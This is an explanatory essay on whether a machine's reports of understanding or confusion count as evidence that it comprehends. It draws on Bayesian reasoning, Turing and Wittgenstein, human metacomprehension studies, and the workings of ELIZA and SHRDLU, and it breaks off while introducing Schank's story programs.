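# Do a machine's reports of understanding or confusion show that it comprehends?

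## The question and what makes a report evidence

Computer programs that converse in ordinary language also produce sentences about their own understanding. ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s, did this, and so do language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots. Developers train these models to predict text and usually train them further to act as assistants. Whether such sentences are evidence that a program comprehends anything is partly a philosophical question and partly an empirical one about how often the sentences are correct.

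*ChatGPT, do you get what I'm saying?* (Slaats, 2023) quotes a typical report of understanding. In June 2023, the chatbot's answer to the title question began "Yes, I understand what you are saying". Slaats also tried the sentence "Rose saw the man with the binoculars", in which either Rose or the man may have the binoculars. ChatGPT gave only the reading in which the man has them and, in reply to a follow-up question, said the sentence had no other meaning without further context. Slaats concludes that ChatGPT does not understand, and that it will always answer "yes" when asked whether it does, because "yes" is the most likely continuation. One missed ambiguity in a 2023 system is weak evidence for the first conclusion. The second, if true, mainly weakens the answer's value as evidence, because ChatGPT would say "yes" whether or not it understood.

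A report is any output about the system's own grasp of something, such as "I'm confused" or ChatGPT's "Yes, I understand". A clarification request asks the speaker what they meant. For example, if a user asks for the pyramid and several pyramids stand on the table, the machine may output "Which pyramid do you mean?" These outputs differ in how much they reveal about what the machine has worked out. "I understand" and "I'm confused" fit any message, but "Which pyramid do you mean?" fits very few. A machine that produces that question at the right moment must somehow have worked out that the user wants one pyramid and that the description fits more than one.

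### Senses of comprehension

The word "comprehension" covers several things that people usually have at the same time. One is correct use, which includes answering questions about a message, paraphrasing it and acting on it properly. Another is grasp of meaning, which is knowing what the message is about. A third is felt insight, the experience of something making sense. These can occur separately. A student may apply a formula correctly with no idea what it is for, and anyone may feel insight and be wrong. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without knowing the language, is meant to show that correct use is possible without any grasp of meaning. Without a qualifier, "comprehension" is best kept for grasp of meaning, since that is what people normally want to know when they ask "Do you understand?"

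Comprehension can also be local or general. Local comprehension is whether the system understood a particular message, and general comprehension is whether it can understand anything at all. Slaats's binoculars sentence tests local comprehension, but Slaats uses it to draw a conclusion about general comprehension. People misunderstand particular messages every day, and nobody doubts on that basis that they can understand language.

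A report of confusion can be evidence that someone has not understood a particular passage and also that they are able to understand passages of that kind. If a colleague reads a contract and says that clause nine makes no sense to her, that is good evidence that she has not understood the clause. It is also some evidence that she can read contracts, because noticing a failure to understand seems to require some idea of what understanding would be like.

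Miyake and Norman (1978), in *To Ask a Question, One Must Know Enough*, tested a version of this idea on people. Sixty undergraduates who knew nothing about computers learned a text editor from a manual, a sentence or two at a time, and spoke their questions aloud. Half had first taken a short training session on a related editor. Within each half, some students got an easy manual and the others a technical one. With the easy manual, untrained students asked about more concepts than trained students did, averaging 15.1 against 5.9. With the technical manual, untrained students averaged 12.5 and trained students 15.3, a reversal that became clearer once Miyake and Norman adjusted for how talkative each student was. The title somewhat overstates the finding, because too little knowledge reduced the students' questions but didn't stop them.

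Miyake and Norman also coded the bare remark "I am confused" separately from questions with content, such as what the editor's name stood for. This distinction matters even more for machines, because a program can print "I don't understand" whenever an input matches none of its rules, without any idea of success. A well-aimed request for clarification is therefore much stronger evidence of general comprehension than a stock phrase.

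### Other minds and Turing's oral examination

Nobody directly observes comprehension in another person or in a machine. Philosophers call this difficulty the problem of other minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Other Minds* describes an apparent asymmetry behind it: people mostly know their own thoughts and feelings without inference, but know those of others only through behaviour. The entry also distinguishes a thin doubt, about what someone is thinking on a given occasion, from a thick doubt, about whether other people are automata with no thoughts at all. This roughly matches the distinction between local and general comprehension.

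John Stuart Mill answered the thick doubt with an argument from analogy. Other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do when I have feelings, so they probably have feelings too. This argument does not cover machines, because they don't have bodies like mine. Alec Hyslop's later defence of it doesn't cover them either, because it relies on the principle that similar physical states cause similar mental states, and a computer's physical states are not similar to a brain's. The main alternative is an argument from best explanation, which holds that minds explain people's behaviour better than any rival hypothesis, such as God controlling everyone else like puppets. This argument does not require a similar body and could in principle extend to machines.

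With machines, however, the rival hypotheses are not far-fetched. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues point out in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) that developers train language models to reproduce the patterns of human conversation. A language model therefore learned to talk about inner states by imitation, whereas an animal that shows signs of pain did not acquire them by imitating creatures in pain. Their paper, like most recent work on machine self-report, is about consciousness, so its conclusions bear more directly on felt insight than on correct use or grasp of meaning, but the point about imitation applies to all three.

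In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued that no machine would equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and knew that it had written it. Merely signalling a feeling would not be enough, since that was "an easy contrivance". Alan Turing replied in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that, on the strictest reading of this demand, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same standard, the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man, which is solipsism. Turing observed that people usually don't argue over this problem of other minds and instead adopt the "polite convention" that everyone thinks.

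Turing wanted machines to be checked before they were given the benefit of the convention. Examiners already used the oral examination, or viva voce, to find out whether a student really understood something or had learnt it "parrot fashion". Turing imagined one for a machine that had written a sonnet containing Shakespeare's line about a summer's day. The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine answers that it would not scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine replies that nobody wants that comparison. The examiner objects that Mr Pickwick calls Christmas to mind, and Christmas is a winter's day. The machine answers that "a winter's day" means a typical one, and Christmas is a special one.

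Turing took Jefferson to have in mind something like a recording of someone reading a sonnet, which could not get past the examiner's first question. The examiner in Turing's invented dialogue never asks whether the machine understands the sonnet. The machine has to answer questions that a designer could hardly have listed in advance, so fitting answers demonstrate an ability that it would only be asserting if it said "I understand." They show directly that it uses words correctly, and its grasp of their meaning can be inferred from that. Turing was more guarded about felt insight. He granted that there was some mystery about consciousness but denied that anyone had to solve it before answering the question in his paper.

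Some philosophers, following the later Wittgenstein, would object to the phrase "by inference". They hold that behaviour is a criterion of mind, tied to what mental words mean, rather than a clue to something hidden behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, philosophers have found it hard to say exactly what a criterion is. If the view is right, a long and successful oral examination comes close to settling whether the word "understands" applies.

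*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) takes Turing's reply to its limit. It describes a machine that no observation or interaction could tell apart from a person, and argues that anyone who still denies the machine equal standing must be appealing to something beyond the shared evidence. That seems right only if the evidence is limited to behaviour. How engineers built the machine is also an empirical matter, and an observer who knows that history knows something the conversation does not contain.

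### How far a report should move an observer

The value of a report as evidence depends on how much more probable it is if the system comprehends than if it does not. This number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. All the figures in the following example are invented.

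Suppose an assistant understands half of the messages it receives. It outputs "I understand" after 98% of the messages it has understood and 95% of those it has misunderstood. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03, so the report raises the probability that the assistant understood the message from 50% to 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.95), or about 51%. The report is almost no evidence of comprehension, even though the assistant makes it nearly every time it has understood.

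A second assistant also understands half of its messages. It outputs "I'm confused" after 40% of the messages it has misunderstood (its hit rate) and 5% of those it has understood (its false alarm rate). The ratio in favour of misunderstanding is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8, so a report of confusion raises the probability of misunderstanding from 50% to 8/9, or about 89%. The report is strong evidence when it appears, even though it is missing after 60% of the misunderstood messages. No report of confusion follows 95% of the understood messages and 60% of the misunderstood ones, so its absence raises the probability of comprehension from 50% to about 61%, which is higher than the probability after the first assistant's "I understand".

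The probability of misunderstanding after a report of confusion depends on the starting odds. If the second assistant misunderstands only one message in twenty, those odds are 1 to 19. The same "I'm confused" then raises the probability from 5% to 8/27, about 30%, so most of the assistant's reports of confusion are false alarms.

For local comprehension, experimenters can estimate figures of this kind. They give a system messages whose correct interpretation they already know, score its answers, and compare the scores with its reports. This treats correct use as a stand-in for grasp of meaning, which Searle would reject. Experimenters can't do the same for general comprehension, because they would need one group of machines that everyone agreed could comprehend and another that everyone agreed could not. Chandaria and colleagues describe the same obstacle for consciousness, where there is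 no confirmed case of a conscious machine against which to calibrate behavioural signs. Their illustrative Bayesian model gives current language models a probability of having the capacity for consciousness that ranges from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on which theories one favours and how one reads the evidence. They present this spread to show how sensitive the result is to assumptions, and warn against treating it as an empirical range. A similar exercise for general comprehension would probably produce about as wide a spread.

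### When the observer knows the cause

The calculation so far assumes that the observer does not know why the report appeared. Suppose a programmer now explains that the machine prints "I understand" every time the user presses the return key. Given that rule, the sentence was certain to appear whether or not the machine comprehended the message. Writing R for the report, C for comprehension and K for the known cause,

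P(R | C, K) = P(R | not C, K)

and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The observer returns to whatever odds were reasonable before the report. Learning about the rule does not show that the machine understood nothing; it only removes the report from the evidence.

Judea Pearl described a closely related effect called "explaining away". In his example, which *Unifying Computing and Cognition* quotes, a homeowner gets a phone call about a ringing burglar alarm and hurries home, then hears on the radio that there was an earthquake nearby, which makes a burglary less likely. If the earthquake was enough by itself to set off the alarm, and earthquakes don't affect the chance of a burglary, then the risk of burglary is no higher than usual. If earthquakes only sometimes set off the alarm, the ringing is still some evidence of a burglary.

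A report becomes worthless in this way only if the observer fully knows its cause and that cause is independent of comprehension. Imagine a machine that prints "I'm confused" after any message of more than 200 words and also misunderstands long messages more often than short ones. Because length is related to comprehension here, the report is evidence for someone who cannot see the message, though someone who can count the words learns nothing more from it. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) cites a similar worry that a language model may report an internal state accurately even though the report does not causally depend on that state.

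Full knowledge of the cause is the harder condition to meet once a system has learned its phrases from data. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the phrase "as an AI language model", a standard opening for denials of consciousness, through the training text of some small open models. The phrase never occurs in one corpus of 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text) that developers used for initial training. In the much smaller set of curated dialogues for later training, it occurs about 2,664 times per billion tokens. This is strong evidence of where the wording came from. But Šekrst adds that even a complete explanation of a sentence's wording leaves open whether some internal state also helps produce it. People learn to talk about their feelings from other people, and their reports count as evidence because there is separate evidence that the reports vary with the feelings.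 Šekrst concludes that nobody has shown such a dependence in the models, not that there is none.

### Testimony and symptom

An observer can treat a report as testimony or as a symptom. An observer who takes "I'm confused" as testimony believes the sentence, so it has to mean something as the machine uses it. The words need not mean anything if the observer takes them as a symptom, because a symptom only has to tend to accompany misunderstanding, as a rash accompanies measles. If the second assistant in the example had always output "blue" in place of "I'm confused", the likelihood ratio would still be 8, and an observer who had kept a tally could use "blue" just as well.

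Testimony has stricter requirements. Šekrst requires that the word "I" pick out the system that produces the sentence, and that the state the sentence describes play a part in producing it. A tape of someone saying that it is raining keeps its meaning, but it is not evidence of today's weather. The natural test is whether the report would have been different if the state had been different and the prompt the same. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets a similar standard for introspection, requiring a causal connection between the model's internal state and the content of the self-report. The 200-word rule would fail both tests but could still be a useful symptom.

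People seldom need to ask what makes another person's report evidence. Some philosophers count testimony as a basic source of knowledge about other minds. According to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026), consciousness research gives weight to human reports because a large body of behavioural, neural and developmental evidence already supports them. The paper argues that with a language model, the observer supplies the background of experience that makes the words intelligible as testimony.

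Using a machine's testimony as evidence of general comprehension is also circular. Anyone who believes that a machine understands because it says "I understand" has assumed that it means something by "understand", and a machine that means something by its words already has some general comprehension. This problem doesn't arise when nobody disputes a system's general comprehension and the question is only whether it understood a particular thing, which is why it makes sense to ask a colleague whether she followed the last point.

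Reading the report as a symptom avoids the circle but requires evidence from outside the report. Chandaria and colleagues suggest looking at later behaviour. If a system outputs "I'm finding this confusing", it should then show signs of confusion, such as clarifying questions, slower work, more errors or more hedging. The absence of these signs would not settle whether local comprehension failed, since the report might still coincide with failures on the message that prompted it. Checking the answers to that message tests this more directly.

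## How well people's reports of understanding track their comprehension

People's reports of their own understanding are the obvious standard for judging a machine's reports. Psychologists have compared people's reports with their performance since the 1970s and found the reports much less accurate than people usually assume.

### Readers who miss a contradiction

Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each and told them to look for contradictions. In two of each student's texts, the last two sentences contradicted each other. One text, for example, reported that voters' preferences fluctuated frequently and then explained "this stability". The students could reread the text at any time, so poor memory does not easily explain a miss. They then rated their understanding from 1 to 4. The researchers counted an "illusion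 of knowing" whenever a student missed the contradiction but rated their understanding 3 or 4.

Illusions occurred in 6.4% of cases when the text was one paragraph long and the contradiction was worded as a reference to something already mentioned, as in "this stability". They occurred in 51.1% of cases when the text was three paragraphs long and the contradiction was worded as new information ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). According to the researchers, "this stability" makes readers look back for the stability in question, which they don't find, whereas they simply add a new claim to what they already have. In two earlier pilot studies, a passage contradicted something readers had to infer from a 1,600-word text, and 92% and 95% of readers were confident that they understood the passage.

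The published counts also include the ratings from cases where students caught the contradiction, which are needed to calculate a likelihood ratio. Students gave a rating of 3 or 4 in 97 of these 122 cases (80%) and in 45 of the 66 where they missed the contradiction (68%). The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, not much better than the ratio of 1 for a machine that always prints "I understand". On one-paragraph texts the figures were 77% and 50%, and on three-paragraph texts they were 83% and 76%, so the ratings gave some information about comprehension of the short texts and very little about the longer ones. These figures may slightly understate how informative the ratings were, because a student who catches a contradiction might reasonably give a lower rating to a text that makes no sense.

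Glenberg and colleagues proposed that readers assume they understand a text until something goes wrong, such as meeting an unfamiliar technical term, rather than checking their comprehension continuously. This assumption takes little effort and is usually correct. If the proposal is right, "I understand" often means only that the speaker has noticed no problem, whereas "I'm confused" follows a definite sign of error. Reports of confusion would then tend to be better evidence than reports of understanding.

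Children are even less likely to notice that they don't understand. In a 1977 study, the psychologist Ellen Markman asked children in the first three grades to help her improve the instructions for a card game. The instructions mentioned a "special card" but never explained what made a card special. Third graders noticed the gap with little prompting, but many first graders noticed it only when they repeated the instructions or tried to play. In *Realizing that you don't understand* (1979), Markman studied whether older children notice inconsistencies in what they hear. To notice an inconsistency, a child has to remember both statements, draw the necessary inferences and compare the results. Markman concluded that children in the third to sixth grades can do all this but don't do it spontaneously. A child who reports no confusion may therefore not have checked whether what they heard makes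 sense.

### Judging one text against another

Most later studies have tested whether people can tell which texts they understood better. Each participant reads several texts, rates their understanding of each one and takes a test on all of them. The researchers correlate each reader's ratings with that reader's scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that the reader ranked the texts perfectly, and 0 that the ratings were useless for ranking them.

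The average correlation between readers' ratings of their comprehension and their test scores is low. Ruth Maki's 1998 review of studies from her own laboratory found an average of 0.27, and a meta-analysis by Prinz, Golke and Wittwer (2020), *How accurately can learners discriminate their comprehension of texts?*, found 0.24. The usual measure in this research is called gamma. If a reader rated two texts differently and also scored differently on them, guesswork would give the higher rating to the text with the better score 50 times in 100. With a gamma of 0.27, this happens about 63 or 64 times in 100. The ratings are better than guesswork, but not accurate enough to replace an examination.

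Unreliable tests could produce low correlations between readers' judgments and their test scores, even if readers judged their comprehension accurately. Glenberg, Sanocki and colleagues (1987) ruled this out for their results in *Enhancing Calibration of Comprehension*. Their evidence suggests that readers judge how familiar they are with a text's general subject rather than what they learned from that text. Readers judged their comprehension more accurately after a pretest that gave them feedback on their knowledge.

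In Glenberg and Epstein's *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, students of physics and music theory read 16 texts from the two fields and rated their confidence that they could verify inferences from each text. Their confidence was a good guide to which field they would do better in. Within a field, however, students with more expertise were worse at telling which texts they had understood. This is probably because an advanced physics student finds every physics text familiar, so familiarity cannot help her identify the one she misread. For these students, a report of understanding was better evidence of whether they could follow texts of that kind than of whether they had understood the text they were reporting on.

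The National Research Council's *Learning, Remembering, Believing* (1994) describes feelings of comprehension as often inferences or attributions rather than direct readings of how well the mind is working. Someone who says "I understand" may thus be drawing a conclusion from indirect clues, much as an outside observer would from different ones.

### Ratings that fall after an explanation

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil studied people's understanding of everyday objects rather than texts. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. According to *Understanding, fast and shallow*, participants then rated how well they understood how 48 items worked, such as a zipper or a can opener, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They then answered a question that required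 knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, reports that participants re-rated their initial knowledge after each of these stages, that the ratings dropped strongly, and that many participants were shocked by their own ignorance. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth.

The illusion was much weaker for facts, procedures and stories. People who say they know a country's capital or how to cook pasta are usually about right. Much of this difference may come from one of the causes Keil suggested for the illusion, which is that it is hard to test your grasp of a mechanism without knowing what a complete explanation would look like. Anyone can check whether they know a capital by trying to recall its name. Keil also pointed out that people rarely give explanations, so they have few past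 failures to learn from. Another suggestion was that people mistake what they can see in an object for what they know about it.

Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, repeated the basic experiment with 240 people and again found that ratings fell after an explanation. The effect was statistically clear but modest, at about 0.3 standard deviations of the individual changes. Ratings also fell for things that participants had not explained, so that people who had tried to explain a zipper reported knowing less about how snow forms. This complicates the usual interpretation, in which explaining a device reveals specific gaps in one's knowledge of it. A failed explanation may also lower confidence in general. Ratings can fall just because people give them a second time, so two of the three experiments included a group that explained nothing. Explaining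 still lowered ratings in those experiments.

Tests of what people know give stronger evidence of overestimation than a lower second rating, which is only another report. In an international survey, *Explaining public understanding of the concepts of climate change, nutrition, poverty* (2020), over 70% of respondents initially said they could explain climate change, but only 41% chose both the definition and the explanation that scientists accept, from three options each. The gap was smaller for healthy nutrition, which over 70% said they could explain and at least 63% answered correctly.

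Some of the apparent overconfidence may arise because the word "understand" is ambiguous. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how it uses radio waves. Similarly, a person who rates their understanding of a zipper six out of seven may mean, correctly, that they can operate one. If so, an experimenter who then asks them to explain the mechanism is testing a different kind of understanding. The same ambiguity would affect any comparison between a machine's "I understand" and its test scores, so anyone making the comparison has to specify what the machine is supposed to have understood.

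### Wittgenstein on "Now I can go on"

All these experiments count a report as wrong when the person fails the test, whatever the person felt. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued for this standard in the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). He imagined one person writing down the numbers 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while another tries to find the rule. Suddenly the second person says "Now I can go on!" That person may have tried out formulas until n² + n − 1 fitted, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or simply thought "that's easy" and continued the series.

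Wittgenstein argued that none of these events is the understanding itself. The watcher could have understood without the formula, by noticing the differences instead. The formula could also have occurred to someone who had no idea how to use it. The same two objections apply to a feeling of sudden ease. Wittgenstein therefore thought it misleading to call "Now I can go on" a description of a mental state. He compared it to a signal, and said that listeners judge whether the watcher used it correctly by what he goes on to do, such as writing 41 and then 55.

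A watcher who says he knows how to go on and then fails may still have been right. If something unforeseen interrupts him, he can still say that he did know how to go on when he said so, but he can't say this if he simply gets stuck. When the formula occurs to him, he is justified in saying that he can go on, because he has learned algebra and has used such formulas before. His words don't describe that history, but without it the formula would be no reason to expect him to succeed.

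Ylikoski adopts Wittgenstein's view that understanding is an ability and lists three ways to demonstrate it: controlling a thing, predicting what it will do, and explaining it. He treats the feeling of understanding as a separate experience and a fallible sign of the ability. Some philosophers object that understanding consists in having an internal model of the thing understood. Ylikoski accepts that such a model may cause understanding, but replies that people judge whether the model is correct by what its owner can do, so performance remains the standard.

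Wittgenstein's examples are convincing against the idea that a particular experience makes "I understand" true. They are less convincing against the idea that a lasting inner state makes it true by producing the ability to go on correctly, because a person can be in such a state without noticing it. Someone who thinks words can be used correctly without any grasp of their meaning will also say that going on correctly is only evidence of understanding. On Wittgenstein's account, though, a machine's "I understand" would not be false merely because no feeling accompanied it. It would matter whether the machine could go on correctly. It is less clear on his account whether the words are the same signal when they come from something with a very different history.

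### Why people accept each other's reports

Despite these results, people still accept each other's reports of understanding, and they have some good reasons to. The reports do track comprehension, weakly for texts and mechanisms and fairly strongly for facts and procedures. A mistaken "I understand" is also often easy to correct, since the listener can ask a question or watch what happens next. The first reason could apply to a machine, but only after someone has measured how its reports relate to its performance. We can't infer a machine's correlation from the human one of about 0.25, since it could be higher or lower.

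People also rely on being built alike when they interpret each other's reports. A listener knows from her own experience that when a passage makes no sense to her, she usually cannot paraphrase it or act on it. By the argument from analogy, the same is probably true of a speaker who says "I'm confused". If the argument works, it shows that the speaker's reports are about as reliable as the listener's own, which the experiments suggest are not very reliable. But being built alike also justifies applying results from tested people to others. A teacher can learn from a study of 94 students in Wisconsin that her own students may miss contradictions and still feel sure they understand.

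The argument from analogy does not cover machines, and measurements of one model may not hold for another trained differently. But identical copies of a model resemble each other more closely than any two people do, so if researchers measure how often the model's reports of confusion are correct, the result should apply to every copy used in the same way.

Finally, speaker and listener learned words like "understand" in similar circumstances. When a child says "I get it" and then puts the pieces together wrongly, an adult will tell her that she has not got it yet. Such corrections connect the words to performance, and Wittgenstein also tied their correct use to performance. A language model learned the words mainly from text by people who had been corrected in this way, so it may have picked up when people say "I understand" without anyone correcting its own use of the phrase. If developers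 trained a model's reports against its actual successes and failures, its history would be closer to the child's in this respect.

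## Early rule-driven programs that said they did or did not understand

Programmers wrote the rules of the conversational programs of the 1960s and 1970s by hand, so observers can look up what caused a program to report understanding, rather than having to infer it as they do with people and language models. ELIZA and SHRDLU, two of these programs, printed similar sentences about not understanding the user, but for very different reasons.

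### How ELIZA chose its replies

*ELIZA* (1966) describes a program by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT. The user typed a message on a typewriter linked to a shared computer, and the program typed a reply. ELIZA took its rules from a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who encourages patients to keep talking by turning their statements back to them.

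The program scans the message from left to right and looks up each word in a list of keywords. The longest list Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50. As it scans, the program swaps pronouns, so "my" becomes "your". It also cuts the message down to a single phrase. If it reaches a comma or full stop after finding a keyword, it deletes everything that follows. If it has not yet found a keyword, it deletes everything before the punctuation mark instead. For example, it deletes "Well" from "Well, my boyfriend made me come here".

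A phrase may contain several keywords, so the script ranks some of them. In "I know everybody laughed at me", both "I" and "everybody" are keywords. DOCTOR gives "everybody" a rank of 2 and "I" no rank, which counts as 0. The program therefore bases its reply on "everybody" and may answer "Can you think of anyone in particular". Weizenbaum wanted this result because people who say "everybody" very often have a specific person or event in mind.

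The program then tries to match the phrase to one of the keyword's patterns, which Weizenbaum called decomposition rules. One pattern is (0 YOU 0 ME), where 0 stands for any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A reassembly rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), then inserts the third piece into a stock sentence, giving "What makes you think I hate you". The rule works the same way whatever the third piece is. Weizenbaum compared the program to a foreigner who catches only the words "I am" in "I am very unhappy these days" and politely asks "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" Most patterns have several reassembly rules, and the program uses each once before repeating any.

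Many messages contain no keyword, and the program may then return to something the user typed earlier. It stores a rewritten copy of the phrase for this purpose whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, the user types "Bullies", and the program prints a question linking this to an earlier remark, repeated as "your boyfriend made you come here". Otherwise, the program prints the next of four stock lines. One is "I am not sure I understand you fully". The others are an invitation to continue, a question about what the message brings to mind, and a question about whether the user has strong feelings about the subject.

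The script has two other lines about understanding. "I understand" is the last of four replies to "Yes", so a user who keeps typing "Yes" will get it every fourth time. When "am" is the chosen keyword but "I" does not come straight after it, as in "Am very tired", the script alternates between "Why do you say 'am'" and "I don't understand that".

These rules do produce the kind of conversation Weizenbaum printed. According to *ELIZA Reanimated* (2025), programmers found the original code in his archives and got it running again after more than 60 years. With the 1966 script, its output matched the published conversation except in two places.

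ELIZA's lines about understanding do not depend on whether the program has made sense of a message. "Rain fell all night" is easy to understand, but it contains no keyword, so it can trigger "I am not sure I understand you fully". Nonsense that contains a keyword gets a confident reply. Terry Winograd (1974), in *Five Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, gave the example of "I am therefore I think", to which ELIZA would reply "How long have you been therefore you think". Even a missing keyword does not reliably trigger the "I am not sure" line, which in the long run follows at most a quarter of such messages.

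For Weizenbaum, the crucial test of understanding was whether someone could draw valid conclusions from what they had been told, not just keep up a conversation. ELIZA fails this test with every message, since it discards nearly all of them as soon as it has replied. Its reply "I am not sure I understand you fully" is therefore apt whenever it appears, but it would be just as apt after the messages that get confident replies. Its appearance does not show that ELIZA understood one message any less than another.

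### From concealing misunderstanding to revealing it

In the 1966 paper, Weizenbaum wrote that one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been "the concealment of its lack of understanding". The psychiatric setting made this easier, because a therapist can act as if he knows almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. But Weizenbaum thought that a system would have to reveal its misunderstandings to communicate effectively with people, because otherwise they would have no reason to supply the information it lacked.

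Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, repeated the point and presented a new version of ELIZA that could calculate. In one conversation the user explains how to work out the areas of circles, spheres and squares, says that the radius of a ball is 10, and asks for the ball's area. Nobody has told the program what shape a ball is, so it asks whether to assume that a ball is a circle. The user says no. The program then suggests a sphere, the user says yes, and the program prints the correct area. Later the user states that a globe is a sphere and that a sphere is an object, then asks for the area of a globe. The program answers without asking anything.

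In the same conversation, the user has taught the program a few German phrases, including "wieviel ist" for "what is". The user then asks for the square of a number but types "is" instead of "ist", and the program replies, "I didn't understand you". When the user retypes the question with "ist", it gives the right answer. A German speaker would hardly have noticed the slip, but the report was accurate, because the program had failed to turn the question into something it could calculate. Weizenbaum pointed out that "Let me try to define what the call of the sea means" would get the same reply even though it contains five of this script's keywords, so missing keywords are not the only cause of the reply.

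Weizenbaum was willing to say that programs like this one understood. He argued that no test of understanding is absolutely reliable, even between people, who understand each other only well enough for their purposes. We feel understood when someone asks relevant questions and finally answers ours or solves our problem. By such criteria, he wrote, the programs whose conversations he had printed "understood what they were being told". This is a claim about correct use for a limited purpose, and it seems fair for the calculating program. It is harder to accept for DOCTOR, if he meant to include it, because DOCTOR solves no problem for the user.

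### Users who credited ELIZA with understanding

People's tendency to attribute understanding to a program based on superficial responses is now called the ELIZA effect. The effect is well known, but the original evidence for it is limited. In 1966 Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He didn't say how many, or how he had tried to convince them, and he asked what experimental design would make such a test more rigorous.

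Weizenbaum's best-known example is about his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it and, after typing a few sentences, asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well the program maintained the illusion of understanding. His interpretation is plausible, but her request does not necessarily show that she felt understood, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

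Users' instructions also encouraged the illusion. Weizenbaum told people trying DOCTOR for the first time to imagine that they had a problem to take to a psychiatrist, to pretend they were talking to one, and never to step out of that role. If they did, the replies got worse very quickly. In his view, users created much of the illusion themselves by crediting the program with background knowledge and insight, and by finding explanations for odd replies until there were too many to explain. He did not single out the lines in which ELIZA mentions understanding as the cause. The sample conversation can give readers the same illusion. It seems to develop from one topic to the next, but every reply except the last is based only on the message just before it.

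Later stories about ELIZA are also not always clearly about Weizenbaum's program. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) says that Bernie Cosell wrote a copy in the programming language Lisp soon after the 1966 paper appeared. This copy spread over the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, and almost everyone forgot Weizenbaum's version. The same paper argues that Weizenbaum had set out to study how people come to mistake such a program for an intelligent one, and that ELIZA's success ended up encouraging the mistake.

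### SHRDLU and the three pyramids

*Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (Winograd, 1971) describes SHRDLU, a program that answers questions, carries out commands and accepts new information in ordinary English. SHRDLU controls a simulated robot arm above a simulated table of blocks and pyramids, with a box to put them in. Winograd chose a tiny subject so that he could give the program detailed knowledge of it.

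*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a long conversation with the program SHRDLU, with notes on each step. The user first tells SHRDLU to pick up a big red block, and it does. The user then types "Grasp the pyramid", and the program replies "I don't understand which pyramid you mean".

To reach this reply, SHRDLU first uses its grammar to analyse the sentence as a command made up of the verb "grasp" and the noun group "the pyramid". As soon as it has put together a noun group, it starts to work out what the group refers to. It treats "pyramid" as a condition that an object has to meet, and searches for matches in a database of facts about the table. One such fact, (IS B2 PYRAMID), records that the object labelled B2 is a pyramid.

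SHRDLU has a small program for the word "the". Because "the" implies that the user has a particular object in mind, the program looks for a single match or for one that the conversation has already singled out. The table holds three pyramids and nobody has mentioned any of them, so SHRDLU has no object to pass to its grasping procedure and instead prints that it doesn't understand which pyramid the user means.

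Three turns later, SHRDLU interprets the same phrase, "the pyramid", without difficulty. The user asks what the box contains, and SHRDLU answers "The blue pyramid and the blue block". The user then asks "What is the pyramid supported by?", and the program replies "The box". It takes "the pyramid" to mean the blue one because its last answer mentioned that pyramid.

The search that reveals an unclear reference also helps SHRDLU interpret ordinary sentences. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could refer to a blue pyramid already on a block or to a block already in the box. The program first treats "the blue pyramid on the block" as a single noun group and looks for such an object. When it finds none, it takes "the blue pyramid" as the object to move and "on the block in the box" as the place to put it.

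When the user asks how many things are "on top of" green cubes, SHRDLU replies that it isn't sure what the phrase means and offers a choice between directly on the surface and anywhere on top. A moment earlier it had accepted the same phrase in a command, where the context made the meaning clear. Winograd had written both paraphrases into the program's dictionary, so it had not discovered the two meanings itself.

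The program's reply to an unknown word is simpler. When the user begins a question with "Does a steeple", SHRDLU interrupts with "I don't know the word 'steeple'". This report comes from a failed dictionary lookup, which is not much more sophisticated than ELIZA's search for keywords. Unlike ELIZA, SHRDLU names the unknown word and can use a definition of it. After the user defines a steeple as a stack containing two green cubes and a pyramid, SHRDLU replies "I understand", says correctly that there are no steeples on the table, and builds one when asked.

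### Schank's story programs

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his students wrote programs meant to understand short texts. Three of the students developed an early one, MARGIE, at Stanford. According to Winograd's 1974 lectures, MARGIE could paraphrase "John killed Mary by choking Mary" as "John strangled Mary". It could also infer from "John gave Mary some aspirin" that Mary was sick.

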